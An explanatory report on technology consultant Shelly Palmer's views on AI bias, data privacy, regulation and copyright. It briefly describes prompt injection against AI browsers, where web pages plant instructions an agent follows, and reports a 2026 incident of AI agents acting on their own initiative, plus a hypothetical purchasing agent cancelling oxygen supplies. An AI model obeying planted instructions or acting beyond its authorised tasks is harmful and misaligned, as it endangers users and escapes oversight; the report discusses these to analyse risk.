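# Shelly Palmer on AI ethics: bias, privacy and corporate responsibility

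## Who is Shelly Palmer, and which AI dangers does he put first?

Shelly Palmer is an American technology consultant who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) for business people. He runs The Palmer Group, a consulting practice for large companies, and is a professor of advanced media in residence at the Newhouse School, Syracuse University's communications school. He also writes a daily newsletter, with an essay on Sundays, and offers a free online course called Generative AI for Execs. His views on AI ethics (biased algorithms, personal data, what a company owes the people its software affects) are spread across many short pieces, and he has never set them out as a theory.

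Palmer has worked in television and advertising throughout his career and is a past president of the National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences. His faculty profile, Syracuse University's *Shelly Palmer*, lists work as a composer, producer, writer and director, five books, a weekly column for the advertising magazine Adweek, and regular appearances on Good Day New York, CNN and CNBC, but no AI research. He brings to the subject a long familiarity with how companies adopt new technology.

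His readers are mostly executives, though news sites as far apart as New Zealand and Saskatchewan reprint his columns, so he reaches general readers too. A typical piece suits executives because it is short, covers one news item or worry, and ends with something to do. His best-known essay on AI dangers, from 2023, has fewer than 700 words, gives most of its ten dangers a sentence or two each, and ends by directing readers to his course. He makes many more claims than he can support in so little space.

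Palmer writes about AI, and companies also pay him for advice on it and for talks, including some on the ethical use of data. He lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta among his clients, and he sits on the board of 1-800-Flowers.com, a gift retailer that has its own customer data to protect. A consultant who works with dozens of companies learns which policies exist only on paper and what staff do when unsupervised, which few academics get to see. This work may also make him somewhat less independent, since the firms that build the most powerful AI systems are among those that pay him.

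There is a little evidence that Palmer will criticise a client in public. In *I Can't Believe 'Dear Sydney' is Still in Heavy Rotation*, he returned to a Google commercial that he had attacked the day before. In it, a father uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Palmer called it one of the most disturbing commercials he had ever seen. But a commercial is an easy target, and the complaint does Google little harm. His treatment of the advertising business itself would be a harder test, and the 2023 essay gives a mixed result. He puts personalised advertising, on which Alphabet and Meta both depend, first on his list of harms, but he names neither company.

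### Two questions about a lender's scoring tool

One invented example can illustrate the four terms a reader of Palmer needs. A bank buys a tool that scores loan applicants, and it rejects anyone who scores below a cut-off. The tool learned its patterns from the bank's past loans, its training data. Suppose that among applicants who would have repaid, the bank rejects 12 in 100 from one district and 4 in 100 from everywhere else.

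That gap is a case of algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in an AI system's outputs. Such error doesn't always disadvantage a group of people, but here it does. A tool that scored every applicant five points too low would also be biased, without favouring one district over another. Data privacy is people's control over how others collect, use and share information about them. It becomes an issue here if the tool uses applicants' shopping records without their knowledge and without giving them a way to refuse. Transparency means openness about when an organisation uses AI, how the system reached a result and where its content came from. The bank isn't being transparent if a rejected applicant cannot find out that software scored her, or why she scored low. AI governance covers the policies, roles and checks the bank uses to direct and oversee its use of AI. Someone approved the tool,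 someone should be reviewing the rejections each month, and someone needs the authority to switch the tool off.

Someone who asks whether it is wrong to use this tool is thinking about the applicant. She would have repaid, but the bank turned her away because of how her neighbours had behaved, and it gave her no reason she could contest. If this wrongs her, it does so even if no one ever finds out. But people disagree about what fairness requires. Some will say that the tool must make errors at the same rate in every district, others that it need only treat equal scores equally, and a bank can argue over this for a year while the tool keeps scoring applicants.

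Or one can ask, as a risk manager would, "What could this cost us, and who answers for it?" A rough calculation will answer the first part. If *p* is the chance that the bias comes to light, *L* the bank's loss if it does, and *C* the price of the repair, then the repair pays for itself when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the repair costs $400,000 and a scandal would cost $10 million, a 5 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $500,000, and the bank should fix the tool. At 2 per cent the expected loss is $200,000, and the bank can leave the tool alone unless its risk tolerance (how much possible loss or harm it will accept for a benefit) is unusually low, even though the rejected applicants are just as badly off in both cases.

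Palmer mostly asks the second question. He treats ethics as something a company governs, with named owners, reviews and records. Calculating what the company stands to lose is useful because it can produce a budget and a deadline, and people who share no moral theory can agree on it. Its weakness is that harm to outsiders counts only so far as it comes back to the company as a cost. Palmer also appeals to principle. In the 2023 essay he speaks of injustice and unfair pricing, and he asks the industry to champion safe, ethical practices, while conceding that nobody has yet fully defined them. Because he advises boards, that concession may explain much of his preference for the second question, since a company can always work out its potential losses even when there is no ethical standard to audit itself against.

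### The 2023 essay

Palmer published *AI: The Unseen Threat & The AGI Smoke Screen* in June 2023, and the full text is on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. Newspapers that spring were full of warnings that such a system might outwit and destroy humanity. Palmer opens with these warnings and says they are misleading. He argues that the real threats are already present in ordinary digital life, and that "tech titans and the media" are drawing attention away from them.

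He then lists ten harms that he says are possible with tools already available to anyone. Advertisers use personal data to target their ads and let AI revise them until people respond, which he calls automated persuasion. Deepfakes (convincing synthetic images, audio or video) can ruin a reputation or disrupt an election. The list also includes hacking, cyberwarfare and market manipulation, in which he imagines trading bots working with bots that post messages to move a share price. Governments can track people by their faces, phones and Wi-Fi signals, and he adds that some employers track their staff in similar ways. AI can discriminate in policing and recruitment, in medical treatment where the data under-represent a group, and in the prices that different customers see. The tenth item is that existing laws do not protect personal, corporate or government data against misuse.

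In one entry, Palmer adds an argument to his warning. He says employers may not ask job applicants their sex at interview and so do not store it, which leaves an engineer who wants to check a hiring system for bias without the data to do so. This is the most specific point in the essay, and it treats bias as something that has to be measured.

Palmer argues that the danger is already present, but seven of his ten entries describe what AI *can* do or what governments *can* do with it. He says outright that something is happening only when he covers advertising, pricing, workplace monitoring and the state of the law. He gives no figures, cases or sources. This doesn't make him wrong, and several of the items were common knowledge by 2023. But a reader can't tell from the essay which of the ten was doing the most damage, and an executive with the budget to fix only two would want that information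 to choose between them.

Palmer's discussion of regulation, which follows the harms, suggests a motive for the smoke screen. He writes that the AI industry would like to regulate itself or, failing that, have governments impose rules quickly, because clumsy rules would favour big companies, which can afford to game them, and shut small ones out. He does not quite say that the talk of extinction is meant to bring this about, though the two passages are easy to read that way. He still wants comprehensive data privacy law, and he goes on to urge readers to look at the present. That appeal is milder than the essay's title, because he writes that we should not *just* fear a future of over-intelligent machines, which leaves room for some fear of it.

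Reed Smith, an international law firm, recommended the essay to clients in a one-minute note, *Real fears*. The note repeats several of the harms and agrees that grand talk of the future distracts from them, but it misreads Palmer as holding that the immediate threat "is not AI". Palmer closes by arguing that AI is the immediate threat, in the form of the narrow, unglamorous systems that companies already run. Clients who relied on the note might have stopped worrying about such systems, including their own hiring software.

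### Does talk of extinction crowd out the rest?

Against Palmer, one can reply that present and future harms can both be urgent, and that people can work on both at once. His charge that talk of extinction is a smoke screen holds only if attention is scarce and worry about extinction takes attention that privacy or discrimination would otherwise get. Palmer gives no evidence for this. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had largely dropped the subject of extinction. By its account, people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and had not turned their attention to data privacy. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it casts some doubt on Palmer's charge.

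Palmer's argument is stronger without an accusation of bad faith. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for addressing present harms first because researchers have limited money and time, and some problems are more pressing. It grants that extreme risks might come. It also cites some evidence that progress had slowed, but that evidence is now out of date. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was asking for a slowdown. *Is there any truth to the AI doom talk?* (Hardy, 2026) quotes the central demand of Amodei's essay, that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly and use the time well.

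Days before Amodei wrote, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023. Fortune also reported that Coxon's post drew over 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

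Palmer had not changed his mind. That same month he attacked Amodei's essay and attributed the alarm to marketing. His 2023 argument would lend that reading some support, since a general slowdown might suit a company that is already ahead, but testimony from inside the companies is evidence against it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that this "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives soften their language for the press and admit to more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for solving the problem in superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people), an admission that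 seems unlikely to work as marketing.

Palmer credits the 10 per cent figure to the researcher who resigned, but it is Hubinger's. The error matters a little because Hubinger was still working for the company his estimate embarrasses, which suggests he was sincere. He could still be wrong, and the figure is only his own judgement. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligent system at all. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

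Palmer's own method is an argument against his position here. A risk manager multiplies the chance of a loss by its size. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10 per cent, extinction belongs at the top of the risk register, above every item on the 2023 list, and anyone who wants to rank it lower has to show that the chance is tiny. Calling the warning a smoke screen or marketing is a claim about the motives of the people who give it, and doesn't change the probability.

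The two sets of dangers also overlap more than they did in 2023. Hacking by AI is third on Palmer's list of present harms, and people who fear extinction worry about AI that acts on its own initiative. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, treats a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the most important evidence so far that such systems no longer always wait for someone to give them work. The background was security testing, in which AI companies remove the usual guardrails from their systems and set them hacking challenges.

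There is still a case for Palmer's order of priorities, given who his readers are. The head of a retail chain or regional bank has no say in how fast Anthropic trains its next model, but she can find out this week whether her hiring software rejects good candidates and what her suppliers do with her customers' data.

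## Where does he say AI bias comes from, and is he right?

Palmer offered an explanation of where AI bias comes from in two stories he told on FIVE, a podcast for marketers. The episode, Emodo's *AI Bias*, apparently dates from 2020, since another guest talks about that year's Black Lives Matter marches.

In the first story, researchers show a model pictures of sheep until it recognises them well, but then it starts to detect sheep in empty meadows. The sheep in the pictures were small white tufts on big green fields, and the model had learned to recognise the fields. In the second, a model seems to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, earlier than a human pathologist can. Then a researcher notices that photographs from doctors' offices nearly always include a ruler, while those taken at home don't. People photographed in a doctor's office are more likely to be ill, so the model had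 learned to detect rulers.

Both errors arise in the same way. The model starts with no notion of a sheep or a tumour. It has pictures, and labels that people have given them, and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels as often as possible. If nearly every picture labelled "sheep" contains a green hillside and few of the others do, grass predicts the label about as well as the animal does, and there is a lot more grass to go on. Nothing in the training penalises the model for using it. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation: it predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the thing to be recognised. (Palmer says the sheep error came from "reinforcement learning", which is training by trial and reward. Learning from labelled examples is supervised learning, but the slip doesn't affect his point.)

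### Where the stories come from

Palmer names no source for either story. The sheep story almost certainly comes from Janelle Shane, an AI researcher who described it on her blog, AI Weirdness (2018). She gave landscape photographs to Microsoft's public image captioner, and its captions included sheep on hillsides where there were none. She had not trained a model, and there was no team of researchers. She also found the opposite error, which Palmer leaves out. The captioner labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers.

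The ruler example comes from Stanford University, where the dermatologist Roberto Novoa and his colleagues trained a model on about 129,000 images of skin lesions. Novoa, who later co-wrote *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) on the hurdles to using such tools in practice, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to take out a ruler only when a lesion worries them. An image with a ruler in it was therefore more likely to show a cancer, and the model was more likely to classify it as cancer. His explanation does not involve home photographs.

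The two stories had already appeared together by November 2019, in the introduction to Science Friday's interview with Shane, *For Better Or Weirder* (2019). Palmer may have taken them from there or from Shane's book, and a few details could easily have changed in the retelling.

One of those changes matters because it alters what the ruler indicates. In Palmer's version it shows where someone took the picture, and a company could fix the problem by photographing everybody in the same place. In Novoa's version it shows that a dermatologist was already suspicious, so the model was partly copying a doctor's judgement. The model loses that help when no doctor has looked first, as with the smartphone app Novoa's team hoped to build. Palmer warns only of false positives, where the model flags healthy people because of a ruler. He omits the more dangerous case, a melanoma that the model could miss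 because there is no ruler beside it, just as he omits the corresponding case of the indoor sheep.

Palmer also says that the model's success had nothing to do with the melanoma, which goes further than Novoa does. According to Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, the model did about as well as 21 dermatologists, and Novoa offered the ruler as a small example of the biases that data can introduce. But other work makes Palmer's exaggeration more plausible. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a model on skin images from which they had removed all information about the lesion. It still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, so the rest of the image must have contained clues to the diagnosis.

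### Would more data help?

Palmer's first remark in the podcast is that "the more data you have, the better it's going to be". The producers start his clip mid-thought (the sentence begins with "But"), so he may have qualified the claim. As it stands, his own two stories are counterexamples.

*Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count for one widely used collection of skin images, in which about 13 per cent of the cancerous images and 5 per cent of the benign ones showed some kind of ruler. That difference was enough for neural networks to learn to associate rulers with cancer. In a training set with 1,000 images of each sort and the same proportions, rulers would appear in 130 cancerous images and 50 benign ones. Answering "cancer" whenever a ruler appeared would be right for 130 of those 180 images, or 72 per cent, without looking at any skin. With ten times as many images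 from the same clinics, the figure would still be 72 per cent. But if the dermatologists had put rulers beside another 80 of the benign moles, rulers would appear equally often in both groups and would not help to predict cancer.

Adding different pictures can therefore remove the error, while adding more of the same helps only with other faults, such as the model having seen only three examples of a rare form of cancer. But someone has to guess which cue is misleading the model before collecting pictures in which it no longer matches the diagnosis, and there are many candidates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined a skin-lesion model and found separate components for measurement scales, blue sticking plasters and reddened skin. In *From What to How* (2025), altering the red colouring in test images cut another model's accuracy on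 melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on everything else from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The model had been treating redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. The researchers then retrained its final stage with random noise added to the red signal, which reduced its reliance on the colour without any new photographs.

Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Developers usually hold back some of their images to test the model, but those images come from the same clinics and contain the same rulers. *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) points out that bias in the images becomes apparent only when someone tests the model on a completely separate set. It describes a network with a reported score of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. When other researchers tested the network on 100 lesions from a collection not used in its training, it got 29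 right. *CAMEO* (2026) still lists rulers among the recurring false cues in skin images.

Palmer ends his ruler story by saying that sometimes "you don't even know what you don't know". That is true, but a buyer can ask the supplier how the model performed on data from somewhere else, preferably somewhere like her own company. If she already suspects that the model relies on a particular cue, someone can test for it directly. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes one such test, in which the researchers add four purple dots, like the marks dermatologists draw on skin, to artificial skin images and measure how much the model's estimate of malignancy changes.

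### From wrong answers to unfair ones

Palmer's stories about the sheep and the ruler illustrate spurious correlation, but they don't explain how software comes to treat women or Black applicants worse than others. Mistakenly detecting sheep in an empty field wrongs nobody. The ruler error could kill a patient, but it endangers anyone with an unmeasured melanoma, whatever group they belong to. On the podcast, the host, Jake Moskowitz, rather than Palmer, brings up harm to groups. He cites the public criticism of Apple and Goldman Sachs over credit and gender, and warns that a good overall accuracy rate can hide a far worse one for a subgroup. Palmer does know about such harm, since his 2023 list includes discrimination.

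Palmer could have used skin cancer as an example. Classifiers that match dermatologists on moles do worse on skin of colour because the training images came mostly from fair-skinned patients, according to *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. This can happen even when the model doesn't rely on a false cue, because it was trained on too few images of dark skin. Palmer's remark about more data is right in this case, provided the new images are of the patients who were missing. A shortage of images can also combine with a false cue. As *CAMEO* explains, if clinics photograph one diagnosis more often on lighter skin, a model can treat the colour of the healthy skin around a lesion as evidence for that diagnosis.

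In both of his stories, Palmer attributes bias to the data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, likewise argued in 2020 that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The philosopher Stinson quotes LeCun in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) and disagrees. She argues that bias can enter at every stage, from choosing the problem and collecting the data to designing the algorithm, building the model and using it. On her account, adding the missing examples is the right fix when a skewed selection of data is the only bias.

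Her best example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. The government had cancelled exams because of COVID-19, and an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to match earlier years. The data included every school's past results, so no group was missing. But the model tied students' grades so closely to their school's record that nobody could get an A*, the top grade, at a school that had never produced one. Students at private schools tended to gain, and students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods tended to lose.

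Stinson also describes a case with no training data. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then hired teachers too slowly. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. A defender of LeCun could reply that people, not mathematics, chose to use alphabetical order, and Stinson would agree that people are responsible. But she is asking where in the system the fault is, which is the more practical question for a company because a buyer who asked only about training data would have accepted the British grading model.

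### What a bias measure can and cannot show

Palmer recommends bias detection tools, but on the podcast he doesn't say which measure of bias they should use. A simple one is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. It compares the share of applicants who pass in each group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination. If 50 of 100 applicants in one group pass and 30 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6, which is below the threshold.

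The ratio does not show why the gap exists. The software may have picked up a false cue, the groups may differ in experience, or the job advertisement may have drawn unusually strong candidates from one of them. A better ratio also does not necessarily mean better treatment. The employer could reach the 0.8 threshold by passing ten more people from the second group (40 ÷ 50 is 0.8) or by failing 13 more from the first (30 ÷ 37 is 0.81), which helps no one. In small groups the ratio is nearly meaningless. If 5 of 10 people pass in the first group and 3 of 10 in the second, the ratio is again 0.6, but one more pass in the second group would raise it to 0.8.

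A company can also satisfy the rule while its software is plainly unfair. Among applicants who would have repaid, the invented bank from the start of this report lent to 88 in 100 from one district and 96 in 100 from everywhere else, a ratio of 0.92. The bank passes comfortably, but it refuses reliable borrowers from that district three times as often as those from elsewhere. To detect this, the bank has to compare errors as well as approvals and know which group each applicant belongs to, a difficulty Palmer raised in 2023 about hiring.

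### Whose worldview?

People may object to what a model learns even when its data are accurate. In *The genie is out of the bottle…and there is no going back*, an interview with the executive search firm Saxton Bampfylde from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Palmer says that large language models learn from the public web and so reflect the world as it is, not as we would like it to be. Correcting them means aligning them with human values, he argues, but people don't agree on values, so there is no standard to use. He says anyone who wants to regulate AI must first ask "whose world-view are we going to impose?"

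His examples are China, where President Xi Jinping has said that models must comply with socialist values, and "traditional" gender roles, which differ between countries and industries. He adds that about half of the public web is in English, while only a fifth of the world's people speak it. He gives no source, but both figures are close to common estimates. Neither figure measures what a given model learned from, because developers select and filter their training text.

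But his figures weaken his argument. If English speakers are overrepresented on the web by a factor of two and a half, a model left alone already reflects a particular worldview, and declining to choose another leaves that one in place. Models also do more than reflect their data, since Stinson cites demonstrations that recommendation systems can give results more biased than the data behind them.

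Palmer also moves too quickly from disagreement about some values to the absence of any standard. In the same interview he grants that most people don't want AI to surface abusive or illegal content, which is already a shared rule. Countries that disagree about socialism can still each forbid fraud. A rule also doesn't need worldwide consent to be firm where it applies. The United States has barred lenders from considering a borrower's sex since 1974, and an American bank can hold its software to that rule even if other countries don't share it. Palmer's argument does support a narrower claim, that firm rules still leave hard choices in applying them, such as which kind of fairness a lender owes its applicants.

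The question of whose worldview a model should have came up in February 2024, when Google's Gemini was depicting medieval English kings and American Founding Fathers as people of colour. After complaints, Google paused the generation of images of people. Palmer called the episode a "small bump in the AI road" and described product development as "Test. Fail. Learn." He wrote that generative AI was in its very early days and that good consumer products are extremely hard to create.

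This is a fair judgement of the damage, since nobody lost a job or a loan over a picture of a king. But he treats the matter purely as a product fault. Pictures of medieval English kings on the web are overwhelmingly of white men, so a model that only reflected its training data would be unlikely to draw them any other way. The more likely cause is Google's attempt to make Gemini's pictures more diverse. If so, Google had already answered Palmer's question for its users, and he didn't comment on that. Whether his advice to test, fail and learn is sound also depends on who the failures would harm. Google could switch off an image tool with little harm to anyone, but a hospital that took the same approach to a skin cancer classifier could miss melanomas in its patients while it learned.

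## What does he say about data privacy, consent and regulation?

Palmer doubts that governments can regulate an AI model's values and thinks they should regulate data instead. He used to oppose data regulation. In late 2010, the Obama administration called for a Privacy Policy Office to help write a "privacy bill of rights" for the internet, and Palmer attacked the idea in a column written from the marketer's point of view. He wrote that the office's name alone should "scare any future-thinking marketer half to death".

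His main argument was about consent. Advertisers want to know what people watch, click and search for, and cable companies could already tell from the set-top box which channel a household had on and for how long. He wrote that everyone, himself included, would refuse if asked to agree to this. Data from anyone who did agree would be useless, because people behave differently when they know they are being watched. He saw no harm in collecting the data without asking, since software reads the logs to pick relevant adverts, and he said nobody could give "even one concrete example" of this hurting a consumer. He wanted the advertising business to win the public over and "make the politicians look stupid", and warned that otherwise it would probably last less than a year.

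Both parts of this argument are weak. If everyone would refuse, that suggests collecting the data in secret wrongs them, yet Palmer treats it as a reason not to ask. Data from willing people can also be useful. Nielsen, the ratings company he mentions in the same column, has long measured viewing in households that agreed to take part, and advertisers have spent billions based on its figures.

He was gloomier in *Understanding Online Privacy*, a companion piece that also ran on the hi-fi site ecoustics. He says that people can't reasonably expect privacy in the 21st century, that there is no hope of it online, and that nothing can guarantee it. He advises people to live like a film star with photographers at the door and never to text, tweet or email anything unfit for the public. He doesn't think government should do this work for them, and says that would be like relying on it for the warning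 on a cigarette packet. The comparison is odd, since governments do require that warning.

The advice works for things people choose to publish. One of his examples is a patient who tweets about a heart problem and then loses her insurance cover, and she could have kept quiet. Another is a driver whose toll tag places her at two booths 70 miles apart within 40 minutes, which means she averaged 105 miles an hour. She published nothing and gave the toll operator her data to pay a toll, so whether the police may use it to fine her depends on a rule about what data holders may do with data later, not on how careful she is.

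### A change of mind

In *The genie is out of the bottle*, the Saxton Bampfylde interview, Palmer says that data privacy and data sovereignty "can and should be regulated". Data sovereignty is control over data by whoever has authority over it. Palmer also uses the term for a company's control over its own data, but here he means public regulation.

He has changed his mind about both the role of government and advertising. In 2010 he denied that personalised persuasion hurt anyone, but the 2023 essay puts it first among the harms of AI. In the interview, he doesn't mention the old columns or say what persuaded him. The change is hard to attribute to his clients' interests, since a strict data law would cost Alphabet and Meta a lot.

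But in both 2010 and the interview, he steered politicians away from the technology his readers were adopting. In 2010 he wanted them to leave data-driven advertising alone and work on securing "our actual privacy". In the interview he wants them to stop fixating on language models and work on data.

### Governing AI through data

The interview's argument is scattered over several answers. Put in order, it goes like this:

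1. AI has too many uses for one rule. It can make office work faster, let people question their own data in plain language, or create new products, and each use needs a different kind of regulation.
2. Rules for AI would favour the largest firms, as he also argued in 2023, because these firms would shape the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture).
3. The kinds of AI that people want to regulate all learn from data.
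4. So if governments had proper data policies, "AI would naturally follow".

The first two steps are objections to data rules almost as much as to AI rules. Data also has many uses, as Palmer recognized in 2010 when he complained that politicians were throwing viewing habits "into the same bucket" as genetic data that could make someone uninsurable. Large firms also cope better with privacy law, because a company with a billion users can ask them for consent when they next log in, while a start-up has to buy its data or persuade strangers to share theirs. And the variety of AI's uses is a reason to have several rules rather than none. The law on lending discrimination already applies to a bank whether it uses software or a clerk.

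The last step depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company pastes 200 customers' claims into a chatbot and asks it to draft letters. A data rule deals with this case very well, because nobody has to know how the model works or agree about its values. The customers gave their details so that the insurer could handle their claims, and the clerk has passed those details to another company. A regulator can ask whether the insurer's contract allows that, whether the chatbot's owner may keep the records or train on them, and how a customer can get them deleted.

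Chatbot records can also reach more people than the clerk would expect. During The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that duty ended on September 26, 2025, but the newspaper still wanted the company to keep a set of user data from April to September that year. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert in the case later searched 20 million chats for copied articles. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) describes a police warrant, apparently the first of its kind, for a user's ChatGPT history.

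Palmer's interview is too reassuring about data privacy. He says that generative AI doesn't search the private web or have access to people's hard drives, and that most of the world's data sits encrypted on private networks, out of reach. That is a fair broad account of what developers train on, but it leaves out what people hand over when they use the product, which is now a lot. OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, asks users to opt in to sharing their stored passwords. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Fortune (2025) that such an assistant needs a person's data and privileges to be useful, and that an attacker who tricks the assistant has in effect tricked the person. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions that the AI follows as if its user had given them. Axios reported that researchers at Brave, a rival browser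 company, found several AI browsers vulnerable to it.

Consent doesn't protect the Atlas user, because she gave it. A data law with a strong security requirement might still help her, by making the browser's owner responsible for the leak. But an agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it. Suppose a care home gives an agent its purchasing records and authority to manage orders. The records show that no one has used the reserve oxygen cylinders for six months, so the agent cancels the contract, and in January a resident needs one. A privacy regulator would have almost nothing to examine, because the data was accurate, the home owned it, and none of it was about a particular person. A rule about AI would have helped, by limiting which orders the agent may cancel without a person's approval.

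Palmer could reply that data law can be broader than this. The European Union's general data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. But this restriction applies only where the software processes personal data, so it would help a rejected borrower more than the resident. Data rules can also make it harder to check for bias, as Palmer's 2023 example of employers who don't store applicants' sex suggests.

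His argument works best for leaks, unwanted reuse and training on personal records, the problems a company is most likely to face when its staff first start using a chatbot. It works much less well for agents, which are built to act.

### The federal rules of 2024

In March 2024 the White House set rules for the federal government's own use of AI, and Palmer summarised them in his newsletter. He calls them an executive order, but they were a memo from the Office of Management and Budget. Agencies had until December 1 to adopt safeguards against risks such as algorithmic bias. They also had to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards and publish a yearly list of their AI systems with the risks of each. Palmer's only comment is that most of the guidelines "are looking at the future through the lens of the past".

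He doesn't say which guidelines he means or what forward-looking ones would be. He may reasonably have thought that a yearly list suits software an agency buys once and leaves alone, but would soon be out of date for AI that changes every few months. But named officers, reviews and written records are much the same as what he asks of companies. The rules also avoid some difficulties he raises in the interview. The government was regulating its own conduct, so it didn't need the world to agree on values, and it was regulating uses of AI rather than AI in general. A federal agency running something like the care home's purchasing agent would have had to think about safeguards before anyone came to harm.

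### Consent and copying

In his 2025 framework for companies, Palmer says that nobody should train a model on data without "clear lineage and consent". Lineage is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. But in the Saxton Bampfylde interview, he says that AI developers have copied everything they could get, and that this is "no different in my mind" from Google copying the web. He adds that all current uses of AI "may be fair use" and that the courts will decide.

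Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without the owner's permission in some circumstances. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for the original. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a model could be lawful without the owner's consent and still break Palmer's rule.

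But the rule can't be taken quite literally, because it would exclude most commercial language models, including those he recommends to executives. Their developers never asked the owners of the web pages they copied. Whether they could have asked is disputed. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the court in the OpenAI litigation, Sag (2026) argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, told the same court that robust markets for training licences already exist. Some deals exist, but the Authors Guild's policy director told NPR that they are still rare because the big AI companies are all in court over training.

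On a narrower reading, the rule covers only the training a company does itself. An insurer that adapts a purchased model using its own claims files would need its customers' consent and a record of which files it used. This is practical, and a lawyer could audit it. But it excludes nearly all the text the model learned from, which the supplier had already gathered, so an executive who told her board that the company's AI rests on consent would be right only about the claims files.

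AI companies rely on the comparison with Google in court, so it has more merit than it may seem to. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable and show short extracts. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance argues that the Google Books and image-search cases differ from AI training. One obvious difference is that a search engine helps people find a work, while a chatbot can produce something to read instead.

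Palmer gives the best example of this himself. On Marketing Architects' podcast *The Truth About AI in Marketing with Shelly Palmer*, he says that ChatGPT claims to have read 2.2 million of his words and can imitate him so well that he can't tell the result from his own writing. "Who do I go see about that?" he asks. Google's index never imitated him. There may be nobody to see, because copyright doesn't protect a style as such. He also explains that developers don't store what a model has learned in a way that would let them identify whose work it came from. This is a good argument for his lineage rule, because someone has to keep that record before training starts.

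Asked what will happen to copyright, Palmer says that the courts will decide and that his own opinion doesn't matter. He says he could argue both sides because he is on both, presumably as a composer and as a consultant. He recalls that an audience at ASCAP, the songwriters' royalty society, more or less booed him off the stage for "telling the truth". His candour is attractive, but he had just raised the question of what is ethical and whom to pay, and a court will answer only the legal part of it, since a company can choose to pay writers even when the law doesn't require it.

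In *Code and content are yearning to be free*, a May 2025 essay, Palmer predicts that both will be free of charge within 36 months. He argues that small models running on ordinary computers are pushing the cost of producing code and text towards zero, so value will move to distribution and trust. He doesn't discuss permission, although the title might suggest that he has taken a side on it. If he is right about prices, though, his argument helps the authors' case, because harm to the market for the originals is one factor that courts consider.

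### Where the courts stand

American courts have so far ruled differently depending on the facts. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that downloading them from pirate sites was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Meta won a similar case because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of harm to their market, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

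But the first appeals court to rule, the Third Circuit, found infringement in September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used summaries written by the editors of Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival research tool. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). So Palmer's suggestion that *all* current uses may be fair use no longer stands. The ruling doesn't decide the matter for chatbots, however. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges explicitly said this was not a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost at once.

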